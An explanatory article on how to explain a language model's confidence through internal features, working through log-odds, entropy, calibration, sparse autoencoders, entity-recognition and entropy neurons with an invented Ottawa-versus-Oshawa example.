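# Explaining a language model's confidence by the strength of its concept features

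## What the explanation claims, and the background it needs

A large language model answers a question by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, and researchers often treat the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence. A feature-based explanation of confidence is meant to account for that probability by the concepts active inside the model when it answered. The approach comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Its measures come from uncertainty quantification, the study of how far people should trust a model's predictions.

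In an invented example, someone asks a model for the capital of Canada, and the model gives Ottawa a probability of 60% and Oshawa, a smaller city in Ontario, 40%. Its preferred answer is right, but 60% is low for a fact found in any atlas. The proposed explanation is that the model's internal signal for "capital city" was weak on this question, while its signal for names that sound like Oshawa was strong. A real model would probably do better on Canada, and the example has only two answers to keep the arithmetic short.

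### From raw scores to a confidence of 60%

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes all the values positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

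If Ottawa and Oshawa are one token each (real names often split into several), the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, because the two probabilities share the same denominator, which cancels. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues note in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A logit of 12.4 is therefore uninformative without the logits of the competing tokens.

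The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is the log-odds:

ln( p(Ottawa) / p(Oshawa) ) = z(Ottawa) − z(Oshawa)

With logits of 12.4 for Ottawa and 12.0 for Oshawa, the log-odds are 0.40. Since exp(0.40) is about 1.49, Ottawa is about 1.49 times as probable as Oshawa. If the two answers share all the probability, Ottawa gets 1.49 / (1.49 + 1), or about 0.60.

Log-odds suit explanations better than percentages because percentages can't exceed 100%. If the model gives Ottawa a probability of 60%, adding 1.0 to the log-odds raises it to 80%. If the probability is already 99%, the same addition raises it only to 99.6%. In percentage points, the second increase looks almost negligible, even though the influence on the model is the same in both cases.

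Another common measure is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. A split of 60 to 40 has an entropy of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two answers, while a split of 95 to 5 has an entropy of 0.20. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer gets which probability, so a model that wrongly favored Oshawa over Ottawa as Canada's capital, 60% to 40%, would also score 0.67. Entropy can therefore show that a model is uncertain, but the log-odds are needed to show which answer it favors and over which alternative.

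Neither number shows whether 60% was the right amount of confidence to have. That is a matter of calibration. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, give the formal condition. For every value p, the answers that a perfectly calibrated model gives with confidence p turn out correct a share p of the time:

P( correct | confidence = p ) = p

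This condition applies only to a collection of answers. If the model gave 60% to each of a hundred capitals and got 95 of them right, it would be badly underconfident about capitals. An explanation of its 60% for Ottawa could still be true, because it accounts for why the model produced that number, whether or not the number matched the model's accuracy. Overconfidence is more worrying. Shorinwa and colleagues point out that a model trained on corrupted or limited data may put most of its probability on a wrong answer and therefore have low entropy.

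Researchers also measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, usually with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gets three questions right with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two wrong with 0.65 and 0.4. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

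Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, pushed the internal vectors of three models along the direction of a concept and recorded the smallest push that changed the answer. Answers that took a smaller push to change were more often wrong. Using the size of the push to detect errors gave AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.75 across five sets of questions, which is well short of reliable.

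A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for ranking answers. For example, a score that always equals the model's average accuracy has no calibration error, but it is the same for every answer. Liang and colleagues found that 146 of the 159 papers they surveyed evaluate uncertainty scores by how well the scores track correctness, and 81 of those report only ranking metrics. A high AUROC is evidence that a signal is associated with errors, but it doesn't explain why the model was unsure.

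### Features and how researchers extract them

The model processes the question through a stack of layers to produce the logits. At each token position it holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this view of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

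Two kinds of component add to the vector. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and feed-forward networks process each position by itself. The vector at any depth is the starting vector for that token plus everything the components have added so far. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and returns one logit per token. Whatever lowered the model's confidence in Ottawa must therefore have affected this one vector, at the position where the answer begins, which makes it feasible to search for the cause.

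The vector's individual numbers are hard to interpret because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual hypothesis, called superposition, is that models store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction, with the directions almost at right angles to one another. A feature is then a direction in the model's internal vectors that represents one concept, and its activation strength is how much of that direction is present at a given token and layer. This account is an approximation. Shorinwa and colleagues cite work that found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles, which no single direction can capture.

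To find the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It works in two steps. Write x for the vector and f for the list of activation strengths:

f = σ( W_enc x + b_enc )

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

In the encoding step, the SAE multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant and applies a function σ that sets negative values to zero. The result is one strength for each feature in the dictionary, and most of the strengths are zero. In the decoding step, each feature contributes its own direction multiplied by its strength, and the sum, plus another constant, is the SAE's reconstruction x̂ of the original vector. Written out for a single vector:

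x = constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + remainder

where d₁ is the direction of feature 1, and the remainder is whatever the SAE failed to reproduce. Shorinwa and colleagues quote a decomposition of this general kind for the word "apple": 0.09 dessert, 0.11 organism, 0.16 fruit, 0.22 mobile and IT, and 0.42 "other". The phone company outweighs the fruit. The size of "other" is also a fair warning about how much a tidy list of concepts can leave out.

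Training balances two aims. As Shu, Wu and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the SAE minimises the squared error of its reconstruction plus a penalty on the total of the activation strengths:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ|fᵢ|

A larger α makes the SAE use fewer features per vector, which makes each feature easier to interpret but the reconstruction worse. The dictionary has many more features than the vector has numbers. For GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the SAE examined in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) has 24,576 features for a vector of 768 numbers. A related network, the transcoder, learns to reproduce a layer's computation instead of the vector the layer holds.

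Training produces directions without names, so a person or another language model names them afterwards, usually by reading the passages that activate a feature most strongly. Another method lists the output tokens whose directions align best with the feature's own. Shu and colleagues report recent findings that names based on output are more useful for controlling what a model writes. The two methods can give the same feature different names, because the text that activates a feature may differ from the tokens it promotes.

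### Three claims in one explanation

With these terms in hand, the Ottawa explanation turns out to contain three claims that could each be true or false without the others:

1. **Meaning.** The feature labelled "capital city" stands for capital cities, and the other stands for names that sound like Oshawa.
2. **Strength.** On this question, the capital-city feature was weak and the sound-alike feature was strong.
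3. **Cause.** Those strengths brought the model's confidence in Ottawa down to 60%.

The claim about meaning fails if the label is a bad summary of what the feature responds to. Suppose the label "capital city" was chosen from passages that all happened to mention parliaments, and the feature actually responds to government buildings. A researcher could then measure the feature's strength perfectly and still misinterpret it. The researcher could find the mistake only by testing the label on text that wasn't used to choose it.

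The SAE gives a number for a feature's strength, but whether that number is weak depends on how strong the same feature is on other prompts. A strength of 2 is weak if the feature reaches, say, 8 when the model is asked for the capital of France and answers Paris with 99% probability. The SAE may also have missed part of the signal. Some of the model's information about capitals would then be in the remainder, and the feature would appear weaker than the concept was.

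Cause is the hardest part to establish, because a feature can be strong and have little effect. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) has the clearest evidence for treating strength and cause separately. It studies the words a model uses to express certainty or uncertainty, not the probability of an answer. Activations looked similar in the certain and uncertain conditions, because features common to both made up most of the total in each. The effects on the logits were very different, so an analyst who ranked features by strength alone would have picked the wrong ones. Features specific to uncertainty supplied most of the push towards the uncertain word. Features specific to certainty contributed almost nothing to the certain word, which was supported by a broad group of shared features as a kind of default.

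So the sound-alike feature might be highly active on every question about Canadian cities yet add nothing to Oshawa's logit. To support the causal claim, a researcher has to calculate what the feature contributes to the log-odds, then change the feature inside the model and check whether the confidence changes as predicted.

Two features may also be too few to explain a model's confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* found that only 307 of the 24,576 features in GPT-2 small correlated significantly with whether the model's answers were correct, and no single feature explained as much as 6% of the variation. Linear probes, simple classifiers that can use the whole vector at once, explained more than 35%. The study concludes that confidence is spread over many features. This goes slightly beyond its evidence, because it measured correctness across many questions rather than the confidence behind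 one answer, and it used an SAE at layer 6 although the probes worked best at layer 11. A single answer could still depend on a handful of features, but the finding is a reason not to accept a two-feature explanation without further evidence.

### Earlier ways of explaining uncertainty

Researchers were explaining models' uncertainty before they had features to use. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, Chen, Du and Ji (2022) used the words of the input. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, two earlier language models, which were trained to sort text into categories such as positive and negative film reviews. Their simpler method deletes one word at a time and records how the probability of the predicted category changes. A fall means the word was supporting the prediction, and a rise means it was lowering the model's confidence. In one review, removing the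 words "dreadful" and "hard" raised the model's confidence in its "positive" prediction from 69% to 93%.

Across a thousand test examples for each of three tasks, removing the words identified in this way tended to raise confidence. A method that needs more computation, because it tests each word alongside many different subsets of the others, worked better overall. Chen and colleagues also noticed that words that strongly supported one category, such as "great", often appeared as the source of doubt when the model predicted the opposite category. This is an early version of the competition in the Ottawa example, with words instead of features.

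However, the method can only attribute confidence to words in the input. Nothing in "What is the capital of Canada?" points to Oshawa. Deleting "Canada" would lower the confidence in Ottawa, but only because it makes the question unanswerable. Oshawa came from the model's own associations, and a method that edits only the input can't locate those. Chen and colleagues list the restriction to single words as a limitation.

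Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) brought concepts into explanations of uncertainty in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*. Their procedure first measures a classifier's uncertainty on each input and splits the inputs into certain and uncertain groups. It then extracts a separate set of concept vectors from each group by factoring the model's internal vectors into recurring parts. Finally, it perturbs the concepts to measure how much each one matters for placing an input in the uncertain group. In their main example, an image classifier mistook a white wolf for a Samoyed, a white breed of dog. The concepts behind the prediction were a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while those behind the uncertainty were a wolf's head, fur and legs.

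This is close to what the Ottawa explanation is meant to do, and Roberts and colleagues showed that it carries over to text. They trained BERT to guess people's occupations from short biographies and examined those it labelled "physician". The most important concept in the uncertain cases responded to female pronouns, among other words, and correlated with gender at 0.3. Removing it changed some predictions, many of them for professors and chiropractors whom the model had wrongly labelled physicians. It also improved a standard measure of fairness by 0.0027, while correcting every such error would have improved it by 0.0069.

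The procedure scores a concept by its importance for uncertainty in general, so it can show that wolf's fur mattered but not how much the fur favoured one label over another. It also reads concepts at a single layer, so it doesn't explain why a concept was strong or weak. And it covers classifiers with a short, fixed list of labels, whereas a language model chooses from a whole vocabulary.

In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) studied modern language models of 9 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received a claim and two pieces of evidence and had to choose between "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". They measured uncertainty as the entropy over those three verdicts. Their method for explaining it, CLUE, finds the attention head in the final layer that matters most for the verdict. It then uses that head's attention weights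 to pick out closely linked pairs of text spans. A separate model, GPT-4o, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The model under study then writes a plain-language explanation around the three most important pairs.

On two datasets, these explanations were more faithful to the model's uncertainty than explanations from prompting alone. An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation behind the output. Sun and colleagues tested this indirectly, by inserting a random word into the input and checking whether the explanation tended to mention the word when it had shifted the entropy. Human readers also found the explanations more helpful. This is probably the most usable of the three approaches for a fact-checker, because it points to the sentences that disagree. But it can only find conflicts in the input, so it has nothing to compare when a question about Canada comes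 without evidence. Attention weights also show which spans the model connected, but not how the connection affected the verdict.

In the same year, Shorinwa and colleagues surveyed the full range of methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty. They sorted them into four families: those that use token probabilities, those that ask the model to state its confidence, those that compare the meanings of repeated answers, and those that draw on mechanistic interpretability. They included the last family largely because it seemed promising. They wrote that links between interpretability and uncertainty were "relatively unexplored", and that identifying which internal features matter for uncertainty was an open problem.

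The gap has since narrowed, though more for detection than for explanation. In late 2026 Liang and colleagues listed 41 methods that read a model's internal vectors and 28 that read the updates its components make to them, but still called both groups under-explored. Most of these methods use the model's internals to estimate uncertainty with less computation than measuring it in the answers. Using the internals improves error detection only modestly, so features would hardly be worth the trouble if catching errors were the only aim. When Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether answers to trivia questions were correct, adding the internal vectors to the output probabilities raised the AUROC from 0.884 to 0.908 for one model and from 0.894 to 0.899 for another.

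Komanduri and colleagues give a better reason to look inside the model, which is that measures based on output offer little insight into why it is uncertain. Two studies use sparse autoencoders to address that question. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) examines whether being unsure and being wrong involve the same features. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) studies competition between features, the mechanism that the Ottawa explanation proposes.

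## Choose which confidence to explain and rule out other causes

"Confidence" in an answer can mean at least five things, which can disagree. Suppose a researcher takes five measurements on the Canada question. The log-odds of Ottawa over Oshawa are 0.40, and the entropy over the two names is 0.67. Six of ten sampled answers are Ottawa. The model outputs "90%" when asked how sure it is, but declines to answer when given that option. These results are compatible because they come from different computations. An explanation that is true of one may be false of another, so the researcher has to choose which quantity to explain before looking for features.

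### Entropy and agreement between samples

Entropy is the natural choice when nobody knows in advance which answers compete, because it accounts for all of them. It also ranks answers about as well as the probability of the top answer does. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares the two on Laya, a model that chooses between fixed options. Laya's entropy-based confidence score is 1 − H / ln k, where H is the entropy and k is the number of options. When Laya withholds its least confident answers, the error rate among the rest is nearly the same with either score.

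As probabilities, though, the two measures are far apart. The model was right 68.8% of the time, while the top answer's probability averaged 0.718 and the entropy score averaged 0.469. For a 60 to 40 split, the entropy score would be 0.03, even though the top answer's probability is 0.6.

Entropy has a worse drawback for explaining why a model confuses concepts. A feature that favours Oshawa raises the entropy when Oshawa is less likely than the competing answer, and lowers it when Oshawa is more likely. The same feature, with the same effect on the logits, would then count as a source of doubt on one prompt and of certainty on another.

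Agreement between samples works better for free text. The researcher draws several answers, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. This semantic entropy is one of the measures in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026). It counts "Ottawa" and "It's Ottawa" as one answer, and computing it requires no access to the model's internals. But each sample is a separate run with its own internal vectors, so there is no single vector to break down into features. Agreement can also be low when the model isn't confused, since a model asked to name any Canadian city could give ten different correct answers.

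### Stated confidence and the decision to abstain

Evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence does not simply report its output probabilities, so one explanation may not cover both. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models a thousand factual questions with four options each. They recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy. In a separate run, they showed the model its own answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

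They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In all four models, stated confidence and output probability each improved the prediction of when the model would abstain, even after the analysis controlled for the other. Stated confidence did this although it was worse than output probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The two signals also depend on different places in the text. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), the researchers intervened on Google's Gemma 3 27B while it rated its own answers to trivia questions. The rating did not change when they altered the vector at the last token before the answer, which produces the answer's logits, but it did when they altered the vector at the line break just after the answer. Replacing the line-break vector with one from a question on which the model had low confidence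 lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while a linear probe on the line-break vector explained 38%.

So a researcher should look for features that explain the "90%" just after the answer, and for features that explain the 60% just before it. Competition between Ottawa and Oshawa might explain the 60% but have little to do with the "90%". Most of the variation in the ratings is still unexplained. The main experiments also kept the model from reasoning in writing before it gave a rating, though Kumaran and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in Magistral, a reasoning model.

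Abstention matters most to users, but it depends on both the model's confidence and how much confidence it requires to answer. In the abstention experiments, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer at a confidence of about 77%. Abstention rates on the same questions ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models. Abstention also depended on how the instruction was worded. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to abstain below a stated confidence, it hardly ever did so at most thresholds until they found a paraphrase that worked.

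They also steered this model by adding the average difference between its internal vectors on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. About 67% of the effect came from probability moving between the abstain option and the real answers, and 26% came from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given confidence. An explanation in terms of competing answers would leave out this change. Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% with the push towards high confidence, so the push didn't make the model better informed.

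### Why log-odds suit a comparison of concepts

The Ottawa explanation concerns the features that favour each of two answers, and of the five measures, only log-odds are defined in terms of both answers. A feature that favours Oshawa always lowers the log-odds of Ottawa over Oshawa, whichever answer is more probable. The log-odds are also computed from one vector at one position, so a researcher can divide them among the features present there.

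The researcher should examine the first token where the two names differ. If a model split "Ottawa" into "O" and "ttawa", and "Oshawa" into "O" and "shawa", that would be the second token. The researcher should also fix the form of the answer, so that openings such as "The capital is" don't take up some of the probability. A multiple-choice format does this, but the order of the options then affects the result. When Kumaran and colleagues ran GPT-4o twenty times with the options shuffled, its accuracy and confidence varied with the order.

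Readers also need to know whether an explanation accounts for the model's raw confidence or its calibrated confidence. Matching GPT-4o's confidence to its accuracy required dividing its logits by 4.1, which turns a raw probability of 84% into 60% when there are two answers. The division shrinks every feature's contribution by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same.

Training can distort the raw figures further. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links a collapse in entropy, where the model's probability concentrates on a few tokens, to a common kind of training that rewards answers a program can check. Calibration is worse where the collapse is more severe. Log-odds are still usable in such a model because they don't bunch up near 100% as percentages do.

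The main weakness of these log-odds is that they ignore every answer except the two being compared. Log-odds of about 0.40 also describe a model that gives Ottawa 6% and Oshawa 4% and spreads the other 90% over the rest of its vocabulary. That model has little confidence in Ottawa, and competition from a similar-sounding city isn't the main reason. The researcher should therefore report both probabilities next to the log-odds, and consider causes of low confidence other than a competing answer.

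### The model may not recognise the name

A model may know too little about the subject of the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that track this in Gemma 2. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each SAE feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other:

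separation = share of known names with the feature active − share of unknown names with the feature active

For unknown-entity features, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of name and selected the top ones, which ruled out any feature that worked only for, say, basketball players. The best features were in the middle layers. One known-entity feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and one unknown-entity feature was active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the made-up film "20 Angry Men".

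Ferrando and colleagues next steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100%, and removing it from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. For comparison, they also steered with ten random features. The added vectors were about twice as long as the vector they changed, so we can't tell from these tests how much the directions affect the model's answers in ordinary use, only that they can affect them. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

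The most important result for the Ottawa explanation is that certain attention heads, which carry facts from the name to the place where the answer begins, attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to known names. So if the model fails to recognize a name, the signal for the right answer can weaken before any rival concept is involved. A researcher who looked only at the two expected features would find the right concept weak, as predicted, and could easily blame the sound-alike by mistake.

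In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, recognising an entity counteracts a default of refusing to answer. Attribution graphs, which map how features raised or lowered one another on a single prompt, show a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user addresses the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and features for known entities inhibit it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and replies that it has no record of him, but it answers basketball for Michael Jordan. Artificially activating the known-entity and known-answer features on the Batkin question makes the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

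The same error can occur without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features even though the model had no correct title to give. Inhibiting the known-entity and known-answer features strongly enough made the model refuse. But the circuit is only part of the mechanism. Activating the unknown-name features on the Jordan question did not produce a refusal, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' natural activations.

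Any current model will recognise Canada, so failure to recognise it probably doesn't explain the 60%. But a known-entity feature shows only that the name is familiar. The model may still be unable to retrieve the particular fact, as in the Karpathy case.

### The whole distribution may be flatter

A second cause has nothing to do with the subject of the question. Before the model computes its logits, a step called layer normalisation subtracts the mean from the final vector and divides it by its standard deviation. Apart from a constant that is the same for every prompt, the log-odds are then:

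log-odds = (u(Ottawa) − u(Oshawa)) · x / s

Here x is the final vector with its mean subtracted, s is its standard deviation, and u(Ottawa) and u(Oshawa) are the rows of the unembedding for the two names, adjusted for the layer's learned weights. Anything that makes s larger brings the log-odds closer to zero. If the top of the fraction is 1.0 and s is 1.25, the log-odds are 0.80 and Ottawa gets 69%. If s doubles to 2.5 while the top of the fraction, which compares the two cities, stays at 1.0, the log-odds fall to 0.40 and Ottawa gets 60%.

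*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines "entropy neurons", which have this effect. They write large vectors in the last layer but hardly affect any particular logit directly. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream have almost no influence on the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to those. The length they add still increases s, which shrinks all the differences between logits together. The model becomes less confident, but the order of its answers hardly changes.

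To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in the model's prediction error, once with s free to change and once with s held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements were about the same. For six entropy neurons, holding s constant removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in five model families, up to LLaMA2 7B.

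These neurons seem to act as a hedge against confident errors. One in GPT-2 small makes the model's correct predictions slightly worse but its confident errors less severe. It is especially active when a passage repeats and the next word is easy to predict. Holding the neuron at its average activation from before the repetition cut the entropy by up to 70%.

Later work found that entropy neurons can slightly affect which answer a model chooses. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models a false statement followed by the same sentence to complete, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and then fixed the entropy neurons at their average activations. In the small model Phi-1.5, among cases where the answer had matched neither the false statement nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5% switched to copying the statement, compared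 with 0.3% when random sets of neurons were fixed instead. Among cases where the model had relied on its own knowledge, only 0.4% switched. This small bias could matter when two answers are close, such as 60 to 40.

The mechanism also depends on the model's design. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 without layer normalisation, where the same neurons remain but can no longer rescale the logits. Entropy neurons also don't seem to account for the change in confidence when developers turn a base model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports largely the same entropy neurons before and after that training. But it searched only among neurons with large output weights, and it may have missed some, because Tighidet and colleagues found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B can have relatively small output weights.

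Two other kinds of component lower confidence without a rival concept, and unlike entropy neurons, they favour some answers over others. Stolfo and colleagues discovered "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. One of them, in the small model Pythia 410M, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often, this brings its output closer to ordinary word frequencies and lowers its confidence. A neuron like that would favour the rarer of two city names, whichever was right. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has late-layer features that become active just before a particular word and then lower that word's logit. One of them lowers the logit for "Austin" when the model is about to name the capital of Texas. A similar feature for Ottawa would reduce its lead over Oshawa even if no Oshawa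 feature were active. The exact role of these features is still unclear.

### The model may represent doubt in general

A model may also have internal directions for doubt. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a chat model that is active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". The feature's strength just before the answer separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.732.

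In October 2026 a more systematic attempt followed. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, distinguish four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, incompleteness (missing information), conflicting evidence, and general uncertainty with no particular cause. They build a direction for each kind from words, without any examples of right and wrong answers. For each kind they collect words that express doubt and words that express the corresponding certainty. They translate every word into a direction at a middle layer with the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates how changes at that layer affect the final vector. Then they average each group and subtract:

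direction = rescaled( average of doubt words − average of certainty words )

where "rescaled" means set to length one. The subtraction removes what the two groups have in common. A last step adjusts the four directions so that they are at right angles to one another.

Projecting a token's vector onto the four directions gives a profile of the doubt at that point in the text. To get an overall score, Braun and colleagues take one such reading at the end of the model's reasoning and multiply it by the average entropy over the reasoning. Across three reasoning models and four sets of questions, the score's average AUROC for detecting errors was 0.711, compared with 0.673 for entropy alone and 0.696 for the best competing method.

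Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, and the length of the reasoning alone reached 0.686. Braun and colleagues therefore also compared answers of similar length. Length alone then dropped to 0.524, while their score kept most of its advantage:

| Model | Entropy alone | Internal reading alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.689 | 0.667 | 0.710 |
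| Magistral 1.1 | 0.626 | 0.676 | 0.683 |

The combination did better than either of its parts alone in every model, so the doubt directions contain some information that the output probabilities lack. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that stated confidence and output probability differ. However, the gains are small, and none of the scores is reliable enough to trust on a single answer.

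Braun and colleagues added the directions to the model's vectors one at a time to check that they affect behaviour. The model then hesitated and lost confidence even on simple questions. Adding the ambiguity direction during its reasoning made it doubt the passage. This is good evidence that general doubt can lower confidence, though it rests largely on individual examples.

The four-way profile is harder to trust. It shows each kind's share of the doubt but not the amount, so even a token the model has no doubt about gets a profile. A high reading for "conflicting evidence", the kind that seems to fit the Ottawa case, also wouldn't show which answers conflicted.

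### Checks to run before blaming a rival

One log-odds figure can't separate these causes, but several together can. The researcher needs a version of the question that the model answers confidently, perhaps with a hint added, and should compare Ottawa with more than one wrong city. In the invented figures below, each problem reduces Ottawa's lead over Oshawa to the same 0.4:

| Situation | Ottawa over Oshawa | Ottawa over Toronto | Ottawa over Hamilton |
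|---|---|---|---|
| Confident version | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Whole distribution flatter | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Signal for Ottawa weak | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Signal for Oshawa strong | 0.4 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Flattening divides every lead by the same factor, and a weak signal for the right answer subtracts the same amount from each. Only a strong rival changes one lead and leaves the others alone. The original explanation, with a weak capital-city signal and a strong sound-alike, predicts a mixture such as 0.4, 3.0 and 4.0. Real figures will be less tidy, so each cause also needs a check of its own:

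1. List the most probable answers and merge different wordings of the same one. If the missing 40% is scattered over many tokens, there is no rival to explain.
2. Rephrase the question, and shuffle the options if there are any. If Oshawa gains only in one position or one wording, the format is responsible.
3. Compare s with its value on the confident version, and recompute the log-odds with that value. If most of Ottawa's lead returns, the cause is flattening.
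4. Read the known- and unknown-entity features at the last token of "Canada", and ask the model for other facts about the country. If it fails on those too, the trouble lies with its knowledge of Canada.
5. Remove the general-doubt direction and measure again. If Ottawa recovers against all the other cities, the doubt wasn't specific to Oshawa.
6. Treat whatever part of the shortfall is still specific to Oshawa as the amount that competing features have to explain.

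## Find the features and check their names

If part of Ottawa's lost lead is specific to Oshawa, the researcher needs two directions inside the model, one for "capital city" and one for names that sound like Oshawa. Several methods can provide such directions. They require very different amounts of resources, and none guarantees that a direction represents the concept it is named for.

### Where the features come from

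The easiest option is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that someone has already trained. Google DeepMind has released SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, hosts many more. Training an SAE doesn't require a list of concepts, so its features can reveal a confusion the researcher hadn't thought of. But an SAE may have no feature for the concept the researcher wants to study, and if nobody has published an SAE for the model, the researcher has to train one for each layer they want to examine.

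An SAE is enough to measure how strong the "capital city" feature was, but transcoders are more useful for finding out why. They take more work, because the researcher needs one for every layer being traced. They can also produce the right output through a different computation from the one the model uses.

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can find its direction without the dictionary. One way is to collect prompts with and without the concept, train a linear probe to tell them apart, and use the probe's weights as the direction. Another is to average the vectors in each group and subtract one average from the other. Both methods need labelled examples and find only what the researcher looked for, but they can be more accurate than a dictionary. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tried to read a word's first letter from the vectors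 of Gemma 2 2B, and no SAE they tested did this as well as a probe. However, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that a successful probe shows only that the information is in the vector, not that the model uses it.

The Jacobian lens needs neither a dictionary nor labelled examples. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer ℓ, they measure how a small change to the vector at one position changes the final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones. They then average over positions and a thousand prompts:

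J = average of ∂x(final, t′) / ∂x(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

The result is one matrix per layer. Combining it with the unembedding gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), the direction for a token w takes this form:

d(w) = Jᵀ u(w)

Here u(w) is the token's row of the unembedding, adjusted for the final layer's learned weights. The more of d(w) a vector contains, the more it inclines the model to output w, immediately or later. Each direction has a name because it belongs to a token. Using these directions can also take little work. Komanduri and colleagues used ready-made matrices for all three models they studied.

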